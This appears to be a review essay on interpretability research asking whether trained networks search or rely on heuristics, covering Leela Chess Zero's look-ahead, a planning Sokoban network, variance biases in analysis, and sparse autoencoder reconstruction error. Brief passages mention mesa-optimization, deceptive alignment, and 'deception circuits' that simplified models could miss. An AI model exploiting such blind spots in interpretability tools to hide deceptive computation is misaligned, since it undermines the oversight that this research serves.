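Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine that combines a neural network, which suggests moves, with a conventional search program, which explores where they lead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 Small, and it chooses a move in a single pass. Even so, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

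The network treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so every square has its own activations at every layer. This let the researchers state a precise hypothesis in advance: if the network looks ahead, it may store information about a future move at the square where the piece will land.

In one of their puzzles, for example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate on the third move, counting both players' moves. If the hypothesis is right, activations at h4 should affect whether the network chooses the knight move, even though no piece goes to h4 until two moves later.

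Jenner and colleagues tested this by making small changes to each position, such as adding or removing a piece. They kept the changes that greatly affected Leela's choice but barely affected a smaller, weaker version of the network, since a change that affects a shallow heuristic would probably affect both. They then patched activations from the altered position into a run on the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square with no obvious role in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

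The researchers also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting just one of this head's attention weights to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move, and Leela seems to use them to compute what a piece could do after the third move. A probe could read the square of the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

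Together these results are strong evidence of look-ahead, but the way the researchers chose their positions limits what can be inferred. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded the puzzles that the weaker network could solve, because pattern recognition might be enough to solve those. They also discarded the ones Leela got wrong, because they could not know which line of play to look for in those. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. The filtering made sacrifices more common. It also raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, from 47% to 83%. The results are weaker for the other 17%.

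Such heavy selection is reasonable for testing whether the network ever looks ahead, since a few clear cases are enough to establish that, but it doesn't show how often the network does so. Before the researchers removed the easier puzzles, the same kinds of experiment gave noisy results and often small effects. If they had stopped there, they might have reported little sign of look-ahead in a network that uses it.

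Jenner and colleagues' other filter kept only puzzles that the network solved. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that this filter excluded thousands of positions in which the network looked ahead and then played the wrong move. They applied the network's final move-choosing step to its earlier layers to see which move it would have played had it stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer favored the right move but the final output did not. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, they found the same signs of look-ahead. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that the network solved.

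A preference for safety seems to have overridden the correct move. In 68% of these puzzles the network replaced the solution, usually a check or a capture, with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activity of a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. So this network uses both look-ahead and heuristics, and the heuristics sometimes override the look-ahead. Someone who judged the network only by its moves would see it play cautiously and miss sacrifices, and might well conclude that it cannot look ahead.

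Internal search requires comparing alternatives, and none of this evidence yet shows that. Jenner and colleagues tested look-ahead along a single line of play. A network could examine one promising line and, if it turned out badly, fall back on a safe move without comparing the two. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) came closer to showing search. In puzzles with alternative lines of play, disrupting the squares in one line often led the network to choose another, which suggests it had represented both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh appeared to be near the network's limit.

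Cruz's results varied greatly with the type of position. The attention head that carries information back from the third move mattered most when the opponent captured on the square of the first move. Patching any single head had little effect when the third move landed on the same square as the opponent's reply, or when all three moves landed on different squares. The network may look ahead less in those positions, or it may spread the computation over many heads, and patching one head at a time cannot distinguish the two.

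Leela is also an unusually favorable case for finding search, because training rewarded the network for reproducing the search program's output in one pass. Whatever it learned is probably specific to chess. Jenner thinks the network is quite unlikely to contain a search procedure that someone could redirect to a different goal.

### Signs of planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player has to push every box on a small grid onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner without a target loses the level. In 2019, Guez and colleagues designed a network that learns to play the game well through reinforcement learning alone, without being given a model of the game's rules. It has three convolutional layers, which run three times for each move, and a memory that persists from one move to the next. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues,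 reports that the network has 1.28 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 Small.

The Sokoban network's behavior suggested planning before anyone studied its internals. It solves more levels when researchers show it the opening position several times before letting it move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) measured a gain of 4.7% from six of these "thinking steps", with larger gains on levels that need longer solutions. Without the extra time, the network tended to push the first box about four steps too early in levels where placing that box can block the rest.

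The network also seems to walk in circles to gain time for computation. It often does this at the start of a level, before touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. Its intended box movements, as read by a probe, changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still, it replaced some of the circling with standing still, and the total time spent on the two stayed the same.

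Complex heuristics might produce behavior that looks like planning, so in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) required evidence from inside a network before saying that it plans. The evidence has to show that the network forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence its actions.

They guessed that a plan would consist of a direction for each square, either the direction in which the network will next push a box off it or the one in which the player will next step onto it. Probes could predict both far more accurately from the network's activations than from the picture of the board. The directions usually joined up into routes, which grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Some routes ran into an obstacle and then changed, which suggested that the network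 was evaluating them. Extra thinking steps made the routes better predictions of what the network eventually did.

For the last requirement, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short route and a long one for the player, and another 200 with a short route and a long one for a box. The network normally takes the short route, so the researchers edited its activations to represent the long one instead. Edits to the last layer made the player take the long route in 98.8% of attempts, and made the box take it in 80.6%. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively. This comparison was necessary because an arbitrary disturbance can sometimes produce the behavior a researcher hopes to see, as it did fairly often for the player.

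### How the network solves one level

These experiments showed that the network has plans and acts on them, but not how it makes them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how it does so from its weights. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid laid out like the board, and the researchers identified 59 of them as path channels. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that the network plans to push a box right from there. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

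The researchers traced the planning process through a level with a misleading route between a box and its target.

1. The network's first layers detect the box and the target, and activate path channels on the squares around them. These squares are the starting points of two chains, one running forward from the box and one running backward from the target.
2. The network extends both chains square by square. It does this with kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer uses to compute each square from its neighbors. Some kernels continue a chain in a straight line, and others, with smaller weights, make it turn.
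3. The backward chain reaches a junction, where it could continue upward or turn left. The kernels for straight lines are stronger, so the upward route gets the higher activation. Channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, and the upward route suppresses its rival.
4. The upward route meets a wall, turns, and meets another wall.
5. Walls produce negative activation. The kernels that extended the route now carry this negative activation back along it, which weakens the route as far back as the junction.
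6. The left turn is no longer suppressed. The chain continues that way until it joins the chain from the box, and the network has a complete route.

To check the fifth step, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activations at the second wall to be positive. The network no longer backtracked, and planned a route straight through the wall. They ran a similar test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation. Making that square's activation positive preserved the plan 85% of the time in channels that store plans for the distant future, but only 49% of the time in channels for the next few moves, perhaps because negative values have other uses there.

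Each part of this process is a heuristic, but together the parts produce several candidate routes, weaken the ones that fail and select among those that remain. A researcher who cataloged the kernels one at a time could still accurately describe the network as a collection of local rules. This illustrates the earlier point that finding simple parts does not rule out search.

Taufeeque and colleagues had first reported, in 2024 and with low confidence, that the network did not search. Their probe had failed to find the value the network assigned to each plan, and the benefit of thinking time did not track how much work a standard search algorithm needed for the same level. A year later, they concluded from the same network that the strength of activation along a route works much like a value. The path channels had contained this evaluation in 2024 too, but in a form the probe could not detect.

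The 2025 paper presents the network as the first agent shown to be a mesa-optimizer, which is reasonable if a crude evaluation counts. The training reward penalizes every step, but the network does not seem to represent the length of a route. It usually finds short routes because their two halves meet sooner. The researchers showed this by planting two unfinished routes in its memory, each two squares from completion. The network chose the 13-step route over the 7-step one. Its objective therefore differs slightly, but harmlessly, from the training reward.

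The network is still far from general-purpose search, which could work out what to do given a new goal or new rules. Its model of what happens after a move consists of weights for pushing boxes in four directions on a grid. Its plans fade as they get longer, and it fails on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares, although multiplying certain weights by 1.2 lets it solve them up to 25 by 25. The researchers can't yet explain what determines when it switches between boxes, or why a small and seemingly irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes its plan. Deceptive alignment would require a network to plan about its own training, which is much harder than planning a route for a box.

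### Why the studies came out differently

The Sokoban network is the smallest of the three, with about a third as many parameters as the maze network and about one eighty-fifth as many as Leela, yet researchers found search in it. Findings from small networks therefore can't be dismissed on the grounds that search appears only at scale. Small size alone does not make a network rely on heuristics, although search over sentences or real-world actions may well require a much larger network.

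The networks differ in several ways at once, so it is unclear exactly how much each difference matters. The task is probably important. A wrong push in Sokoban can make the level unsolvable, whereas a wrong turn in a maze only adds a few steps, and the maze network's training had made the top-right corner a good guess for where the goal was. Defenders of the heuristic picture also cite an Othello network. Othello players need to look ahead, but this network only had to predict which moves were legal. That depends only on the current board, so its task is closer to addition than to chess.

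Architecture also matters, though perhaps less than Turner supposed. Running the same layers repeatedly lets the Sokoban network extend its routes, and the maze network has no such loop. But Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without a loop, which was convolutional and of the same broad type as the maze network. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that a network of this kind represents plans that affect its actions. These findings make it less likely that the maze network's architecture prevented it from planning, and more likely that its training did little to encourage planning or that nobody looked for planning in the right place.

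The researchers also started with different hypotheses. Jenner and colleagues knew which square to examine because they knew the best continuation, and Bush and colleagues decided what a plan would look like before they trained a probe. The team that studied the maze network had written down predictions from shard theory, and designed experiments to find which maze features influenced the mouse. They found context-dependent influences, as they had predicted, but did not explain how the network found its route. A mechanism is easier to find when researchers test for it, whether it is a heuristic or search.

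The same caution applies to the positive results. Researchers chose chess and Sokoban because they expected to find planning there, so two successes are weak evidence of how common search is in trained networks. The architecture also made plans easier to check, because in both networks activations correspond to squares of a board, and a researcher can see whether a suspected plan makes sense on that board. A language model's activations have no such layout, and in most of its tasks nobody knows the best continuation in advance.

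## Networks trained on one easy and one hard function: why analysis favors the simple

Researchers who don't know in advance what a mechanism would look like usually start with whatever stands out in a network's activity. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested how closely the most prominent activity reflects what a network computes. They trained small networks to compute an easy function and a hard one at the same time, then measured how strongly the networks' internal activity represented each one.

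The basic network had four hidden layers and took a row of zeros and ones as input, most of them irrelevant. The easy function returned the value of one input. The hard function indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. No shortcut works for the hard function, because changing any one of the four inputs changes the answer. After training, the network computed both functions perfectly on inputs it had not seen. The functions also had equivalent roles, since each determined one output.

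The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each function explained. Variance is how much the layer's activity differs between inputs, and a function explains a large share of it if its value alone is enough to predict most of those differences. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues report in *Representation biases* (2025) that the easy function explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%.

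The network could still compute both functions perfectly because a faint signal can be clear. Variance grows with the square of distance, so if each function is "on" for half the inputs, a tenfold gap in variance means the easy function shifts the layer's activity about 3.2 times (the square root of 10) as far as the hard one does. The output layer can compensate by giving the hard function's direction about three times the weight.

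Learning the hard function even made the easy one more prominent. The variance due to the easy function kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard function was improving fastest.

### What common analyses miss

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Researchers often plot the first two or three components and discard the rest. In this network, the first two showed clean clusters that matched the easy function but barely reflected the hard one, which appeared clearly only in the third. When Lampinen and colleagues added more easy functions to the training, the hard one moved back one component for each, reaching the sixth with four easy functions. In a related test, they kept only the first two components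 of a network's activity. The network still computed the easy function perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one.

Representational similarity analysis compares two networks without matching their neurons. A researcher measures how much each network's activity differs between every pair of inputs, then checks whether the same pairs produce similar activity in both networks. By this measure, a network that had learned both functions looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy function, and very different from one that had learned only the hard function. Some networks that computed the same hard functions even looked less similar to one another than to networks that computed easy functions of the same inputs.

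Sparse dictionaries may have a similar bias, since researchers train them to reproduce as much of the activity as possible, and getting a faint signal wrong adds little to the total error.

These analyses identify a function the network really computes, since the easy function controls one of its outputs. Researchers go wrong only if they treat this prominent function as the whole computation. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) warn that this mistake could produce a streetlight effect across a field, especially if the signals that are easiest to detect are also the easiest to interpret.

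### Why the hard function is faint

Learning order explains part of the gap. The network learns the easy function almost immediately, and whatever it learns first tends to take up more of its activity. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard function alone before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy function still took up more of the activity.

The rest of the explanation is that a network can represent a nonlinear function in several non-equivalent ways. For example, exclusive or (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is 1. A network could compute it with one intermediate unit that detects when at least one input is 1 and another that detects when the inputs are not both 1, and output 1 when both units are on. It could also use one unit for "only X" and another for "only Y", and output 1 when either is on.

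| X | Y | At least one | Not both | Only X | Only Y | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first method doesn't distinguish between the two middle rows, and the second doesn't distinguish between the top and bottom rows. So no transformation can recover one pair of units from the other, and two networks that both compute XOR can look quite different inside.

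The same table shows how measuring variance can understate the role of a nonlinear function. If all four rows are equally common, the value of XOR explains only a third of the variance in the first pair of units, and likewise in the second pair. The units only help compute XOR, but a researcher who searched only for XOR would think two thirds of their variation was something else. When a unit copies a single input, by contrast, the input's value explains all of the unit's variance.

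To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance they could explain with every combination of the hard function's inputs. This alone left a large gap between the easy and hard functions. When they also trained the network on the hard function first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard function explained slightly more variance than the easy one. The two causes together therefore explain most of the bias in these networks. The correction requires knowing in advance which inputs the hard function uses, and researchers rarely know this for a language model.

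### How general the bias is

In networks of this basic type, the bias persisted across different widths, activation functions and training algorithms, and was larger in deeper networks. Functions that were "on" in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult functions that were "on" in half of them.

The bias toward the easy function sometimes reversed. With moderate dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, several common training algorithms eventually produced a slight bias toward the hard function. In transformers that classified strings of brackets, the simplest property dominated near the output, but nesting depth, a structural property, dominated at the end of the encoder, the part that reads the input. Ordinary convolutional networks favored an object's color over its shape, as expected, since they learn color faster. ResNets,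 which add connections that skip layers, favored shape, although they also learned color faster. With three objects in each image, the ResNets favored color and texture again.

So a researcher can't assume that the weakest signals in a given network are the most complex. It is safer to conclude that a signal's strength depends on many things besides its importance to the computation.

Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces another encrypted result, which someone with the key can decrypt to get the correct intermediate value. An observer without the key could record every internal state of the calculation and still learn almost nothing about how it works. There is no evidence that neural networks do this, and the method is too slow for many practical uses. The example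 shows only that a system can compute systematically without having representations that people can read.

### Variance in language models

Language models provide stronger evidence that variance is a poor guide to importance. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) simplified the middle of GPT-2 by keeping only the 8 of 768 directions with the most variance. These held about 95% of the variance, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441.

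Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, studied six models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two directions held 90% of the variance, and removing the variation along them barely reduced the model's performance. Pushing the activity along the eight highest-variance directions changed the model's predictions only about a fifth as much as equally strong pushes in random directions. But in the Pythia and Qwen models, the final layer's variance was spread widely, and the high-variance directions roughly coincided with the ones that mattered for prediction.

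These results differ from the easy-and-hard experiments, where the prominent signal was a simple function that the network used. The most prominent directions in GPT-2 do almost nothing for prediction, so they are not a simple function obscuring a complex one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar concentration in Pythia-160M, where a single direction holds over 90% of the variance in several middle layers, compared with under 5% before training. A researcher who relied on variance in such a layer might miss both simple and complex mechanisms, which would not by itself bias the count toward heuristics.

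### Simplified models and unfamiliar data

A simplified version of a network can also appear accurate because researchers test it only on familiar data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer transformer on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The model had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening ones. It did so almost perfectly, even when the arrangement of brackets had not appeared in training. When the nesting was deeper than in training, it was right about 75% of the time.

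The second layer finds the matching bracket by comparing positions, each represented by 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues reduced these to fewer dimensions with a method closely related to PCA. With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements it often disagreed with the original, which still got them right. With eight dimensions, it performed poorly at some depths just beyond those in training, where the original succeeded.

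Another simplification, which forced the second layer to put all its attention on the highest-scoring position, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original network well on familiar and new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting. A simplified model can therefore make a network look either more or less capable than it is.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the work with larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code, simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals less often on other programming languages than on Java, though there was no such gap for Java code with deeper nesting. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names, which require the model to find a particular earlier item, than for spaces and keywords. In the most extreme case, simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names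 to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in another language. That head seems to copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same text. This suggests that simplification does more damage to algorithm-like computation, but the evidence comes from small models and a few unusual heads.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, points out that a model could contain "deception circuits" even if researchers find none in a simplified stand-in for it, because two models can produce the same output by different computations.

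Later work is mixed on whether findings on familiar data hold elsewhere. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. In training, a model could succeed either by checking that the brackets were properly nested or by checking only that there were equal numbers of opening and closing ones. The researchers used new strings such as "))((" to see which rule each model followed, and found that attention patterns on the training data helped predict the result. Disabling these patterns, by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions, reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often changed accuracy on new strings substantially. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues conclude that a mechanism may still matter even if disabling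 it seems to do no harm.

A few of their one-layer models judged the new strings by the first bracket alone. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have misclassified about half of the invalid ones. The mechanism that couldn't be seen on familiar data was here a cruder heuristic, not a more sophisticated algorithm.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, obtained more encouraging results with Llama-3-8B. They started from mechanisms that earlier researchers had identified, including the one for indirect objects, and checked whether the model still computed the same intermediate quantities after they changed the language, rephrased the prompt or added typos. In eight of ten tests, this check was better than other methods at predicting whether the model's answer would be correct.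 A well-tested explanation can therefore remain useful on new data, but the check doesn't help with mechanisms that nobody has identified.

### From a hard function to a search

Working out whether four inputs add up to an odd number is hard for a small network to learn, but it isn't search, because it doesn't involve comparing alternatives. The result applies to search only if search is also represented weakly or in a form that common analyses miss.

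Both causes of the bias make this plausible. A network would learn search late if gradient descent builds local patterns first, and there are probably many inequivalent ways to represent a plan and its value. A probe did miss the plans' values in the Sokoban network. But the plans themselves filled most of the network's channels, and a search that keeps many candidates active at once might produce a lot of activity.

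The closest evidence from language models is work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), which Quemy describes. They isolated a "workspace" that carries less than a tenth of a model's activity, and found that multi-step reasoning collapsed when they removed it. This shows that a small share of the activity can support complex computation, although multi-step reasoning need not involve search.

A more serious objection is that much of the evidence for heuristics doesn't depend on variance. Activation patching replaces strong and faint signals alike, and researchers used it to find the circuits for indirect objects and arithmetic. Lampinen and colleagues showed in their own network that interventions can reveal the hard function. They could reverse every answer to the hard function, without changing any answer to the easy one, by shifting the activity in the right direction. The hard function required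 a smaller shift than the easy one because its signal was fainter.

They could do this because they knew what the hard function was. In the 2025 discussion, Lampinen and colleagues reply that researchers usually use regression, PCA or clustering to choose what to intervene on, so the bias can enter before the experiment begins. A strong intervention on one signal can also overwhelm the contribution of another. This reply is weak against the chess study, where researchers knew from each puzzle's solution which squares to patch. It is much stronger for open-ended behavior in a language model, where researchers may have no hypothesis about search to test.

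The detection rates in the earlier formula are easy to work out for the small network, with easy and hard functions in place of heuristics and search. A researcher who looks only at the first two principal components will find the easy function and miss the hard one, so *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. If the researcher already knows both functions and intervenes on each, they will find both, so *a* and *b* are equal. Most interpretability work on language models falls somewhere between these extremes, but we can't tell from these experiments where it falls for heuristics and search.

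## What sparse dictionaries fail to reconstruct

Researchers with no particular mechanism in mind often study a language model through a sparse dictionary, and can then find only what the dictionary's features represent. Every dictionary omits some of the model's activity, and any search the model performs could take place mostly in the omitted part.

### How researchers train a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation *x*, usually a list of a few thousand numbers, into a much longer list *z* with one entry per feature:

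*z* = σ(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*).

Here *E* is a grid of learned weights, *b* and *c* are learned constants, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each feature also has a direction in the model's activity. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's entry in *z* and adds up the results. If the columns of *D* are the directions, the reconstruction is

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*.

Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimize

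‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *S*(*z*).

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. In some dictionaries this penalty is proportional to the number of active features, and in others to their total strength (an L1 penalty). TopK dictionaries have no sparsity penalty and keep only the *k* strongest features. Researchers train transcoders in much the same way, but to predict an MLP's output from its input.

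The reconstruction error is the remainder, *x* − *x̂*. The training objective does not depend on how the model uses *x*, so it gives a part of the activity that strongly affects the model's output no more weight than an equally large part that has no effect.

### Why 90% of the variance is not 90% of the computation

Suppose a layer carries two independent signals. The first is +9 or −9, equally often, and the second is +3 or −3, equally often, so their variances are 81 and 9. Suppose also that representing either signal adds 10 to the sparsity penalty on average. Representing the first signal reduces the average squared error by 81, which is more than the added penalty, but representing the second reduces it by only 9. The dictionary with the lowest total loss therefore omits the second signal and explains 90% of the variance.

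How much of the computation this dictionary explains depends on how the later layers use the two signals. If the choice between two words depends only on the first signal, the model will work perfectly on the reconstruction. It will do no better than chance if the choice depends only on the second signal, or on whether the two signals have the same sign. In the same-sign case, the model fails even though the dictionary contains one of the two signals needed.

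Sparse dictionaries can fail to reconstruct much of the activity in real models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance. Nearly all of that variance lies along one direction, and the dictionaries leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an experiment in which Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

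### Predicting the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the reconstruction error. They used 329 public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from about 16,000 features to well over 100,000. Running the models on 300 passages of ordinary text gave them about 247,000 activations. They fitted a linear map (a fixed grid of weights) on 150,000 of these to predict each activation's error from the activation, then tested it on the rest.

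How well a linear map predicts the error from the activation is a clue to what the error is. In the two-signal example, the error is exactly the missing second signal, which a linear map can recover perfectly. If the error came from features switching on at the wrong strength, its relationship to the activation would be more complicated, and a linear map would mostly fail to predict it.

Engels and colleagues report overall that a linear map can predict about half of the error and over 90% of its norm, or length. Results for individual dictionaries range from 15% to 72% for the error and from 70% to 95% for its squared length. Predicting the length shows where a dictionary does badly, but not what it misses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the 15–72% figures are averages over the error's components, some of which vary much more than others, so they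 are not quite shares of the total. The survey also points out that a predictable error may not be interpretable.

Larger dictionaries had smaller errors, but they usually reconstructed the same tokens badly in the same contexts as small dictionaries. At the two middle layers with the most dictionaries to compare, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant if the number of active features also did. At some other layers, the unpredictable part shrank a little too.

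For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of variance left unexplained by a dictionary with *n* features:

0.186 + 2.708 × *n*^(−0.317).

By this formula, a dictionary with 16,000 features leaves about 31% unexplained, and one with a million features leaves about 22%. The unexplained share never falls below 18.6%, however large the dictionary. That floor is extrapolated beyond the sizes anyone measured, and a different kind of dictionary might not have it.

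The unpredictable remainder, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, also differs from the predictable part in other ways, though the differences are fairly small. They took a dictionary for which the two parts were about equal in size and trained a new dictionary on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable in an automated test.

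The nonlinear error still affects what the model does. Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on reconstructions from layer 20, then added back one part of the error at a time. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, though the predictable part may have helped slightly more for its size.

Reconstruction error can harm later layers without containing a mechanism, because any disturbance to a layer can harm the layers after it. An earlier experiment found that reconstruction errors did more damage than random changes of the same size, which suggested that the errors contained something important. But the gap disappeared when researchers used a fairer comparison, with changes in the direction of the difference between two real activations.

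### What the error does in one circuit

Some of the best evidence about what the error does comes from a grammatical task. After "The girls that the assistants hate", a model should continue with "go", not "goes", so it has to keep track of "girls". Marks and colleagues built a circuit for this task in Gemma 2 2B out of sparse features, with the reconstruction error at each layer as a separate component. The error nodes in attribution graphs serve the same purpose. Researchers following up on this circuit noticed that many of the errors at the last word were important and strongly connected to one another.

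They replaced these errors with their averages in all but the last two layers. This reduced the score to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with every component replaced by its average. Restoring the normal values of about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 then raised the score to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the details of the test. The errors therefore seem to have mattered largely because the model needed them to compute those later features.

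The errors also carried information about the particular sentence. Copying errors from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse, pushed the model toward the other verb form. This makes it less likely that restoring the errors helps only by keeping the model's activity within its usual range.

The researchers suggested that the model builds some features over several layers, and that a dictionary trained on a single layer misses the partly built versions. They could not rule out the simpler explanation that the errors contain ordinary features the dictionaries failed to learn. The results were preliminary, and they were unsure how much to trust experiments in which later components can compensate for missing ones.

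If the suggestion is right, the reconstruction error can hide intermediate steps of a computation, as someone worried about hidden search would expect. But the computation here is tracking whether a noun is plural, which needs no search, so the error can hide heuristics too.

### Attempts to reduce the error

Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that looks for a better combination of the same features. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They also used dictionaries for earlier parts of the model to predict the error, and these accounted for 6–10% of it.

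O'Neill and colleagues instead narrowed the subject matter, training dictionaries on 195,000 medical questions and answers using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They compared these with Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries trained on general text. The medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance, and a linear map could predict less of their error. The medical dictionaries had features for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, whereas the examples from Gemma Scope included features for the word "often" and variations of "get".

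This suggests that much of the predictable error consists of specialized features that a general dictionary has no room for. O'Neill and colleagues describe the nonlinear error as smaller in the medical dictionaries but also report that it makes up a larger share of the activity's variance, and both can't be true if the dictionaries were reconstructing the same activity. Specialization probably helped with missing features but did little or nothing to reduce the nonlinear error.

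*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes removing the dominant direction in models such as Qwen before training the dictionary, then adding it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error in reconstructing the rest of the activity by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models tested, so most of the error remained.

### What the error might contain

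Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three components: features the dictionary hasn't learned, dense activity that no small set of directions can represent, and mistakes introduced by the dictionary. They suspect that the first two make up most of the predictable part of the error and the third makes up most of the nonlinear part. To test this, they treated reconstructions as real activations and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates of dense activity and of introduced mistakes had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts they had added. But the method did not work on artificial data made from random directions, so it depends on real features being arranged much like the ones dictionaries learn.

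There is good evidence that dictionaries miss features, especially rare ones. The predictable error shrinks as dictionaries grow, and specialized dictionaries recover specialized features. O'Neill and colleagues also mention that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million features covered only about 60% of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of dictionary on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. Three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, even TopK recovered only 43%, because the training objective rewards a dictionary for representing the common ones.

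A search mechanism that a model seldom uses could easily be among the missing features. Which features a dictionary captures also depends on the text it was trained on. Researchers found features for refusing requests in dictionaries trained on chats, but not in dictionaries trained on the general text that models learn from first. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unfamiliar inputs often have larger reconstruction errors. A dictionary trained on ordinary text would be poorly suited to showing a mechanism that a model used only in unusual situations, whether that mechanism was planning or a heuristic.

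The evidence for dense or multidimensional activity is less direct. The apparent floor on the error would be expected if some activity never reduces to a few directions at a time. Enlarging a dictionary also barely reduces its error on random Gaussian data, which is dense by construction. Models use curved representations too, such as the circles for numbers in arithmetic, which a dictionary can only approximate with several straight directions. A larger dictionary can approximate a curve more closely, so curvature alone wouldn't produce a floor. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activity using local regions with several dimensions each, but sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity more accurately than this method did. The comparison allowed only one region per activation and ten dimensions per region, so it doesn't settle whether a more flexible method would do better.

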